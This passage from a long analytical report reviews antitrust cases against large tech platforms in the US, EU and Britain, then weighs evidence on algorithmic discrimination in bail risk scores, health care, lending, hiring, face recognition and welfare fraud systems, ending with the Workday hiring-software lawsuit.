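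The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024. They claim Apple makes it harder to leave the iPhone by holding back rival products such as smartwatches, digital wallets and messaging apps. In June 2025 a judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case, which has not yet gone to trial.

Private plaintiffs have done more than the government to restrain app stores. The games company Epic sued Apple and Google in 2020. A judge ruled in 2021 that Epic had not proved Apple a monopolist, but ordered Apple under California law to let developers tell customers about cheaper ways to pay. In April 2025 she found that Apple had deliberately disobeyed the order. Google lost before a jury in December 2023, and in 2025 an appeals court upheld an order requiring it to share its catalogue of Android apps with rival stores.

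### New laws in the European Union and Britain

The European Union had used its existing competition law against Google before most of the American cases began. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission fined Google about €8 billion in three cases, over shopping results, Android and advertising. Judges later reduced the Android fine slightly and cancelled the advertising one. This approach was slow. The Commission opened the shopping case in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024.

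The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, avoids much of this delay by listing duties in advance. It applies to "gatekeepers", broadly companies with at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion whose service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove harm. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above rivals' in search results, for example, and must let app developers tell customers about offers elsewhere. In September 2023 the Commission named six gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Most duties took effect in March 2024.

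ByteDance's inclusion is awkward for both camps. It confirms that a newcomer could become as large as the old leaders in a few years, but the EU now treats that newcomer as a company that needs restraining.

The first fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act came in April 2025. Apple had to pay €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making people choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data. The law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, but each of these was roughly a seventh of 1 per cent, which is unlikely to deter either company unless larger fines follow. Companies can also comply grudgingly. Apple allowed rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024 but at first charged many developers €0.50 a year for each installation beyond the first million.

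Britain took longer to adopt a more flexible system. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gave the Competition and Markets Authority the power to regulate large platforms in January 2025, almost six years after the Furman panel's report. If the authority decides that a company has "strategic market status" in a particular activity, it can write rules for that company alone and fine it up to 10 per cent of its turnover for breaking them.

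In October 2025 it gave this status to Google in search, where Google handles more than 90 per cent of British queries, and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covers the AI summaries in Google's results but not the Gemini chatbot, so British officials had to guess, as Mehta did, how far chatbots would replace search. The status only allows the authority to set rules and does not mean that a company has done anything wrong.

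The United States has no equivalent. In January 2022, a Senate committee approved a bill that would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products, but the full Senate never voted on it.

European and British legislators therefore agreed with those who had warned that the old rules were too slow for platforms. This counts against the sceptics who expected existing law to cope, but less than it may seem, because legislatures can pass unnecessary laws. The American cases test what existing law could do without new legislation.

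### Did the old law reach the platforms?

Khan's most specific legal forecast was that a predatory pricing suit against a platform would be almost impossible to win, and nothing has contradicted it. Even the FTC, which she led, did not accuse Amazon of predatory pricing in its 2023 suit, and none of the federal cases against Google, Meta or Apple relies on that claim. Enforcers seem to have agreed with her about the chances of success.

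Two judges found Google an illegal monopolist under the Sherman Act of 1890, so some people were wrong to draw the broader conclusion from her argument that American law could not reach platforms at all. The judges relied on familiar grounds, exclusive contracts in one case and forcing customers to take two products together in the other, and the 2001 ruling against Microsoft was an important precedent for both. Ohlhausen was right that existing law could confront this kind of conduct. But she had also expected enforcement to protect competition, and the contracts Judge Mehta condemned had been in place for more than a decade when he ruled.

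None of the American cases has broken up a company. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* describes the federal agencies as "0-3" in their attempts, counting the cases over Chrome, AdX and Meta's purchases. People disagree about whether this shows that the law is weak or that the judges were right.

In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Sandeep Vaheesan argues that the law has failed and that two judges recognised unfair methods but left Google able to use them. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government. He notes that the Supreme Court has called selling off businesses the most effective antitrust remedy and held that hardship to the defendant is no reason to refuse it. He also thinks that Apple, Samsung and Verizon could manage without Google's money.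 MLex reported that other critics called the search ruling a cop-out, and itself described the ruling as essentially Google's own proposal.

That last criticism goes too far. Google had proposed only a three-year ban on exclusive contracts, but Mehta made it share data with rivals and supply them with search results for six years. Vaheesan's point about hardship is also stronger for Apple than for Mozilla, whose browser competes with Google's and might not survive a ban.

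The defence of the remedies is that a court should undo the effects of illegal conduct and no more. Mehta distinguished the Supreme Court case that Vaheesan relies on because it concerned an unlawful purchase of shares, which a court can naturally reverse by ordering a sale, whereas Google had built Chrome itself. Eleven former senior antitrust officials from nine Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting neither side. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* described Mehta's approach as consistent with the brief, though one of the firm's lawyers had signed it.

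The evidence favours Mehta on Chrome and the critics on payments. Selling Chrome would have risked damaging a product that billions of people use, and the government's own witness expected only a modest shift in the market. The payments were central to the illegal scheme, and Mehta conceded that leaving them in place could keep distributors loyal to Google and weaken his other remedies. He mentioned a compromise that would let Google pay companies to offer its search engine but not to make it the default. He didn't consider it further because nobody had proposed it and he had little evidence on how it would work.

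Advertising technology is a harder case because Google acquired much of that business, so the objection that it built the product itself has less force. But Brinkema had found the purchases lawful, and a forced sale might have taken effect only after years of appeals. Her order can start to change how the auctions work sooner, provided that Google obeys it and someone monitors its compliance.

The evidence so far partly supports Ohlhausen's prediction that existing law can deal with dominant platforms. Enforcers proved that Google broke the law, but they have not yet shown that a court can restore competition. The data-sharing order in the search case will run for six years, and the appeals court has yet to decide whether Google may keep paying to be the default search engine.

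## Did algorithms discriminate, and more than the people they replaced?

The debate about discrimination confused two questions: whether an algorithm treats similar people differently because of their group, and whether it does so more than the people it replaced. If a manager hires 20 of every 100 male applicants and 8 of every 100 equally qualified women, and a program that replaces the manager hires 20 men and 14 women, the program discriminates against women, but women do better than before. Most of the famous cases concern the algorithm alone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues called for comparing algorithms with people in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, and economists have since attempted this for bail, lending and hiring.

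### What COMPAS got wrong

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10. The maker calls 1 to 4 "low", and the reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for 6,150 black and white defendants.

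| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its conclusion on the errors in the top two rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded that, as the bottom row shows, a higher-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for a black defendant as for a white one, so a judge who relied on it would not be misled about either. On that ground, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. ProPublica agreed that the bottom row was roughly equal but maintained that the errors showed bias.

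Both sides had the arithmetic right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. The result depends on the base rate, p, which is the share of a group that reoffends. If PPV is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend, then

share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × share of reoffenders flagged

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend.

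| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, and do not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

People in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as high risk as those in group B. Flagging another 24 people in group B who would not reoffend would make the rates equal. But then only 12 of the 44 people flagged in group B would reoffend, or 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group A.

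In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, a score that was equally accurate about the people it flagged in each group and caught the same share of reoffenders would still have flagged about 42 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 per cent of white defendants who did not. The actual COMPAS figures were 45 and 23 per cent, so most of the gap that made COMPAS notorious follows from the difference in reoffending rates.

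Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, a score that means the same level of risk in both groups will give different average scores to the two groups' reoffenders, their non-reoffenders, or both. This holds for human decision-makers too, so one could make ProPublica's charge against almost any bail judge.

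The errors can still do harm despite the theorem, depending on how the court uses the score. Chouldechova worked out the effect when a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Suppose the label adds a year in prison. With Broward's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants then serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants. If the label instead brings help, such as closer support on probation, the same errors benefit black defendants.

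The base rates are also open to doubt, because they count arrests. If police patrol a black neighbourhood more heavily, people who commit an offence there are more likely to be arrested than people who commit the same offence elsewhere. That difference then affects the score, and testing the score against later arrests will not reveal it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats the mismatch between what COMPAS measures and what courts want to predict as a matter of fact that does not depend on one's view of fairness.

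ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom it had not followed for a full two years, while dropping comparable people who had not reoffended. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but barely changed the error rates on which the story relied. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalysed the same records by how soon people reoffended, and found no racial difference among people in the same risk group over short follow-up periods.

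The clearest bias in COMPAS by Northpointe's own standard was against women, and it got little attention. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5 per cent reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men, so the label overstated the risk from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Judges with and without a score

Comparing a score with a judge is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Economists have found a partial solution in New York City, where a rota assigns bail judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of people, but some release more than others. If 30 per cent of the people a strict judge releases get into trouble, and 36 per cent of those a lenient judge releases, a researcher can extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.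 This estimates the average risk of the whole group, including the jailed defendants.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applied this method to a machine learning program that was not given defendants' race. When set to release 73 per cent of defendants, the same share as the city's judges released, the program recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for black defendants. Of that gap, 7.9 points remained between white and black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again. A much simpler formula, modelled on a score that many American courts use, produced a slightly smaller gap of 9.1 points, of which 6.7 remained between equally risky defendants.

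The same economists measured discrimination by the judges in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022). The judges' racial gap was 6.8 points, of which 4.2 points were between equally risky people. Together, the two sets of estimates suggest that the programs would have discriminated more than the judges did. However, no court used those programs, and their designers had not tried to limit racial gaps. The gap also shrank as a program released more people.

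Another New York simulation had more favourable results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, that an algorithm built by Kleinberg and others could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people, while narrowing racial gaps. The judges in that study left a lot of room for improvement, since they released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. The two simulations are compatible because better predictions let a court jail fewer people and shrink the racial gap, but only if somebody decides to use them for that.

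In real courts, the gains and losses were much smaller, mainly because judges often ignored the scores. The first randomised trial of a risk score in court, in Wisconsin, covered 1,891 cases and randomly selected those in which the judge saw the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the score's advice 70 per cent of the time. Seeing the score made their decisions neither more nor less accurate, for both black and white defendants. Researchers have since run a second trial in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses the data to redesign the score.

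Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment after Virginia courts began using a risk score at sentencing. When judges departed from the score's advice, they were more lenient with married people and people with jobs, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, and gave black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied.

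Two studies found that racial gaps grew. The economist Albright studied Kentucky, where some scores came with a recommendation of lenient bail. Those recommendations widened the gap between black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than 10,000 court records from before and after COMPAS arrived in Broward County. Once judges had the scores, they locked up fewer black people and fewer white people, but the fall was larger for white people. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the courts, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

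Letting people overrule a biased score does not reliably correct it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

### Health care and the wrong target

The strongest case of learned bias comes from American hospitals, which use software to choose patients for extra care, such as more appointments and a dedicated nurse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

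The program's designers wanted to find the sickest patients, but they had records of spending, so they trained it to predict next year's costs. Two women of 60 might have the same diabetes and the same failing kidneys, but one sees specialists and costs her insurer $9,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work, goes to the doctor less and costs $5,000. A program that predicted both bills perfectly would send the nurse to the first woman. Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with as many chronic illnesses, so the program underestimated their needs as a group, although it did not use race.

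The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by replacing the healthiest white patients above the line with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the black share of those who would get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. In practice, retraining the program to predict a mixture of illness and cost removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among black patients.

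The researchers described the software as typical of an industry whose products affect millions of patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that they tested only one program at one academic medical centre. Their work does not settle whether the software was worse than what came before. Doctors at the hospital could also enrol patients on their own judgement, but this corrected only a small part of the gap.

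The study also supports the sceptics on one point. The researchers found the cause because they had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' records, and could test another prediction target on the same patients, which nobody could have done with a committee of doctors.

Medical formulas can be biased without machine learning. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes the standard estimate of kidney function, which for years included an adjustment that made black patients' kidneys look healthier than white patients' with the same test results. This could delay a black patient's placement on the transplant list. The adjustment was deliberate, and anyone could read it in the formula. American specialists recommended a version without race in 2021.

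### Lending

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues compared online mortgage lenders with traditional ones in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*. They studied loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed American mortgage companies. The lender pays a fee for the guarantee, set by a grid of credit scores and loan sizes, and no longer bears the risk of default. Borrowers in the same cell of the grid cost the lender the same, so if black or Hispanic borrowers in that cell pay more, credit risk cannot explain the difference.

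In the 2019 draft, they paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home, or about $200 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. The gap was 40 per cent smaller at online lenders than at lenders who met their customers in person, and online lenders did not discriminate when they approved or refused loans.

Many people still quote the 40 per cent figure, but the version of the paper that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2022 did not support it. In that version, online lenders' price gaps on loans backed by the two companies were about as large as other lenders'. They were smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves poorer borrowers. The estimated total cost to black and Hispanic borrowers fell from $765 million a year to about $450 million. The study also does not cleanly compare algorithms with people, because most bank staff who met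 customers in person were already using automated underwriting.

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, is often cited beside the work of Bartlett's team, but it compares older statistical formulas with machine learning on the same American mortgages and leaves out human lenders. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the improvement. It also spread interest rates further apart. Most of this came from the method's greater flexibility, and only a small part from inferring a borrower's race from other facts. Leaving race out of the data would not have prevented it.

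The best evidence that automation can reduce discrimination comes from the pandemic. In 2020 the US government guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses, so lenders took no credit risk but still chose whom to serve. Sabrina Howell, Theresa Kuchler and colleagues found that black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated lenders, especially in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their paperwork, they lent more to black-owned firms. Much of the earlier barrier seems to have come from employees deciding whether a small loan was worth the trouble.

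### Hiring

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool became the standard example of biased hiring software after Reuters reported on it in October 2018. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh trained programs on ten years of applications, most of them from men, to rate candidates from one to five stars. The programs learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed those rules but could not be sure the programs would not learn others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters looked at the ratings but never relied on them alone, while Amazon denied that recruiters had used the tool to assess candidates. The case is good evidence for the mechanism Barocas and Selbst had described, but poor evidence of harm, since the company found the bias and abandoned the tool.

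Algorithms had a low standard to beat in hiring, because people discriminate. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies. Applications with distinctively black names got replies 2.1 percentage points less often than equivalent applications with distinctively white names, a loss of about one reply in twelve.

Field studies of screening software are few, and they mostly favour it. Bo Cowgill used a program trained on past decisions to choose some of the interviewees for a technical job. Its candidates were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those chosen by human screeners, and more of them came from unusual backgrounds. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared two designs on a large company's old applications. One learned from past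 hires, and it would have chosen fewer black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The other gave extra credit to kinds of applicant the company had rarely tried. It would have chosen more black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and its choices were more likely to succeed.

Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci studied recruiters who used software for advice. Recruiters who knew applicants' names scored women below men, but the difference disappeared when they also saw an AI score.

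Then employers began giving CVs to language models, and researchers started sending the models identical CVs under different names. The studies reached opposite results.

| Audit | What it tested | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | Three models that match CVs to job descriptions | White names over black ones in 85% of comparisons, and women's names over men's in only 11% |
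| An, Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Chat models scoring about 361,000 CVs | Women over men, but black men scored lowest; worth 1 to 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired |
| Rozado, 2025 | 22 chat models choosing between a man and a woman for 70 occupations | Women, in 57% of choices |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Chat models, with realistic details about the employer added | Black over white applicants and women over men, by up to 12% in interview rates |

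The type of software explains part of the disagreement. The models in the 2024 audit measure how alike two texts are, and nobody had trained them to be fair. Companies train chat models to avoid stereotypes, and this training may have overcorrected some of them. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks also found little bias in simple tests, but bias appeared when the instructions included ordinary facts such as the company's name and culture. An employer who tested a model with a bare prompt could easily have approved one that would discriminate in use.

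A preference for women or for black applicants is still discrimination, and hardly anybody in 2016 predicted it. Those who warned about algorithms expected them to repeat past discrimination, but these models' biases differ from past ones in ways that depend on the vendor and the wording. The average gap may be no larger than it is with human recruiters, but a model's bias can affect more applicants than one recruiter's prejudice, because thousands of employers may use the same model and turn down the same people.

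### Face recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Critics objected that police do not use software to guess people's sex. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of software that police and border guards do use, which judges whether two photographs show the same person.

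NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and black faces than for white ones, and more often for women than for men. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups. Several Chinese algorithms did not have the problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs caused much of the gap. The most accurate algorithms had small gaps, and in searches of a large database a few had none that NIST could detect.

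That last result became the industry's defence, since a buyer could choose a good product, but buyers did not always do so. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the tool that police forces use to search custody photographs, and the Home Office released the results in December 2025. At one setting the tool returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people, including 9.9 per cent for black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement and that independent tests had found no significant bias in it.

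People are also poor at this task. In a 2014 experiment, Australian passport officers accepted 14 per cent of photographs that showed somebody other than the person in front of them, and psychologists have long known that people recognise faces of their own race best. A good algorithm now beats most officers. But while a passport officer checks one face at a time, a police search compares one blurred image with millions of photographs and will usually turn up somebody who looks similar. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for stealing watches after a search matched an image from the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph, though the video alone would have given a detective no reason to think of him.

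### Two government scandals

The worst harm of the period came from welfare offices, through software that was less sophisticated than any of the above.

Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick claims for inspection, and Amnesty International showed in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model gave non-Dutch parents higher risk scores because of their nationality. The officials who examined the claims did not know why the model had chosen them, so they were suspicious from the start without knowing what to look for.

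The model selected some of the victims, but a repayment rule caused the harm. Childcare benefit covered most of a family's costs, and parents had to pay the rest. If they missed a small part of their share or could not document it, officials demanded the whole year's benefit back, often more than €10,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also pursued everyone who had used a suspect childminding agency, many of them families of Turkish descent, without being prompted by an algorithm. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

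Australia's scheme, which the public named Robodebt, used a fixed formula rather than machine learning. From 2015 to 2019 the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. A man who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed unemployment benefit, would be treated as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, enough to wipe out almost all of the benefit he had properly received. He would then have to prove that figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

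Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year and checked with employers. The automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week. It raised at least A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. Some people appealed and won because tribunal members ruled that an average proved nothing. The department accepted these rulings, did not appeal to a court that could have set a precedent, and kept sending letters. In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

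Learned bias therefore explains part of the Dutch scandal and none of the Australian one. In both countries, a crude rule turned small discrepancies into large debts, people had to prove their innocence, and successful appeals did not help anyone else. Automation mostly increased the number of people affected. Virginia Eubanks's prediction that poor people would face such systems first and have the least chance of challenging them describes both cases better than predictions about machine learning do.

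### A verdict for each area

Barocas and Selbst were right that most discrimination by algorithms would be unintended. Amazon's engineers, the hospital software's designers and the makers of face recognition did not intend to disadvantage anyone. The main exception is the Dutch use of nationality. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors hoped that algorithms could narrow gaps between groups, and there is some evidence of this in emergency loans and recruitment but very little in courtrooms. The table gives separate verdicts, from the four set out earlier, on whether algorithms produced unfair differences between groups and whether they did worse than people.

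| Area | Unfair differences between groups | Worse than the people they replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores | Partly borne out: error rates differed by race, mostly because base rates did, and the scores overstated women's risk | Undecided: no effect in the Wisconsin trial, wider gaps in Broward County and Kentucky |
| Health care | Borne out for one widely used program; nobody knows how many others shared the fault | Undecided: no study of what doctors alone would have done |
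| Lending | Borne out, though the price gaps were small | Not borne out: gaps about equal to traditional lenders' or smaller |
| Hiring | Partly borne out: real in tests, but the favoured group varies | Not borne out in the few field studies; undecided for language models |
| Face recognition | Borne out in 2019 and in some products since | Undecided: the best software beats most people, but police searches created a new way to accuse the wrong person |
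| Welfare fraud detection | Borne out in the Netherlands; in Australia the victims were poor people of every group | Borne out, chiefly because of harsh rules, scale and failed appeals |

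## Did discrimination law reach algorithmic decisions?

Researchers found unfair differences between groups in most of the fields they tested, but few of those findings led to a lawsuit. The table lists nine of the best-known cases in which a court, tribunal or agency considered whether the use of software had led to unlawful discrimination.

| Year | Body | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Finland's equality tribunal | A lender scored people by sex, age, first language and home area | Ruled discriminatory and banned |
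| 2019–2022 | US housing department, then Justice Department | Facebook's advertising system kept housing adverts from protected groups | Settled: $115,054 penalty and a redesigned system |
| 2020 | Court in Bologna, Italy | Deliveroo's ranking of riders penalised strikers and sick people | Ruled discriminatory: €50,000 in damages |
| 2019–2021 | New York's financial regulator | Apple Card gave women lower credit limits | Inquiry found no violation |
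| 2022–2023 | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | iTutorGroup's software rejected older applicants | Settled for $365,000 |
| 2018–2023 | Federal court in Connecticut | CoreLogic's criminal record screening harmed black and Hispanic renters | Judge rejected the discrimination claims after a trial; the plaintiffs appealed |
| 2022–2024 | Federal court in Massachusetts | SafeRent's tenant scores harmed black and Hispanic renters | Settled for about $2.3 million |
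| 2025 | Massachusetts attorney general | Earnest's lending model harmed black and Hispanic borrowers | Settled for $2.5 million |
| 2023 to now | Federal court in California | Workday's hiring software harms black, female, older and disabled applicants | Undecided |

### Nine cases and three rulings

Only three of the nine cases produced a ruling on whether the software had discriminated. Two of those rulings found discrimination, both in Europe and both involving crude systems. The Finnish lender refused a man credit based on statistics about people like him, without assessing his own finances. Deliveroo let its highest-ranked riders choose their shifts first, and its ranking treated riders who missed a shift because of a strike or illness the same as riders who simply did not turn up.

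In the Connecticut case, a landlord refused to let a woman move her disabled son into her flat after CoreLogic's software flagged an old shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. The judge held that CoreLogic was not responsible under housing law because the landlord controlled the decision. Workday makes much the same argument about employers' control over hiring.

iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. This is the kind of test that Kleinberg and his co-authors had in mind. But somebody had typed the age limits into the software, so this was ordinary disparate treatment and says little about programs that learn.

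The Facebook case went further, because it challenged how the software itself chose who saw an advert. In 2019 the housing department alleged that Facebook showed adverts to the people it predicted would respond, so a landlord who wanted a broad audience might still not get one. In the 2022 settlement Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to drop a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would bring the mix of people who saw a housing advert closer to the mix eligible to see it. The penalty was trivial for Meta, though it was the most the law allowed.

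The Apple Card inquiry began after a software entrepreneur, David Heinemeier Hansson, complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. New York's regulator examined nearly 400,000 applications and found that men and women with similar credit records got similar terms. This supports the sceptics' view that an investigator with the data can show that a program did not discriminate, as well as that it did. Spouses who share their money can have very different credit records, for example if one has only ever used the other's card, so a lawful result can still look unfair to the people it affects.

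SafeRent's score counted debts unrelated to rent but ignored government housing vouchers, which pay much of a poor tenant's rent. A tenant who pays only $400 of a $1,500 rent is a smaller risk than her credit record suggests. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless an outside expert approved the method. Earnest, a student lender, had considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. Earnest also denied wrongdoing.

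Nine cases cannot show how common unlawful discrimination by software is. More than 80 per cent of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. Experts told Reuters that there may be few lawsuits because applicants often do not know that an employer used such software and because the cases are complicated. The low count is therefore consistent with discrimination being rare or with it being common but hidden. But the settlements show that enforcers could bring cases over adverts, tenancies, loans and jobs under laws that predate the debate. That counts against the broadest warning, on the mathbabe blog in 2014, that "our laws are not equipped".

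### How Workday came to count as an employer's agent

Workday's software runs the online application pages of many large employers. Starting in 2017, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, used it to apply for more than 100 jobs and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job at Hewlett Packard that had much the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

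US employment discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, but it let him try again, according to the law firm Proskauer. He added the argument that Workday was an agent of the employers. The EEOC supported him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

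In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the new argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Appeals courts elsewhere had already held outside firms liable when employers handed them a traditional part of an employer's job. One such firm ran a pension scheme that paid women less than men. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants is also part of an employer's job, and that the laws do not distinguish between a program and a person doing it.

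At the hearing, the judge asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who went to a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could accuse the employers of intentional discrimination unless they knew about the design. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for the deliberate discrimination.

Lin also limited which software makers count as agents. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

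Judge Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had intentionally discriminated, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She let the disparate impact claims proceed. Workday had objected that its tools differ from one employer to the next, but Lin thought that 100 rejections across many industries made it plausible that the tools had something in common.

The plaintiffs' own figures allow a rough check of that inference. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports their claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's first 100 applications had the same chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections would have been about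 1 in 2,700. But people who apply for 100 jobs are mostly people who keep getting turned down, and with millions of applicants, some will get 100 straight rejections by bad luck. His record justified an investigation, which was all Lin had to decide, but it proves very little about the software.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join the age claim (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Unlike a class action, which usually includes everyone affected unless they leave, this "collective" includes only people who join. It is open to applicants aged 40 or over who had used Workday since September 2020 and did not get a recommendation.

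Mobley had to meet only a low standard, which was to make substantial allegations that one common policy had affected all the proposed members. News reports treated the ruling as a major victory, though its only immediate result was that the court would notify possible members. Judge Lin thought the members' claims would succeed or fail together because all of them depended on whether Workday's system put older people at a disadvantage.

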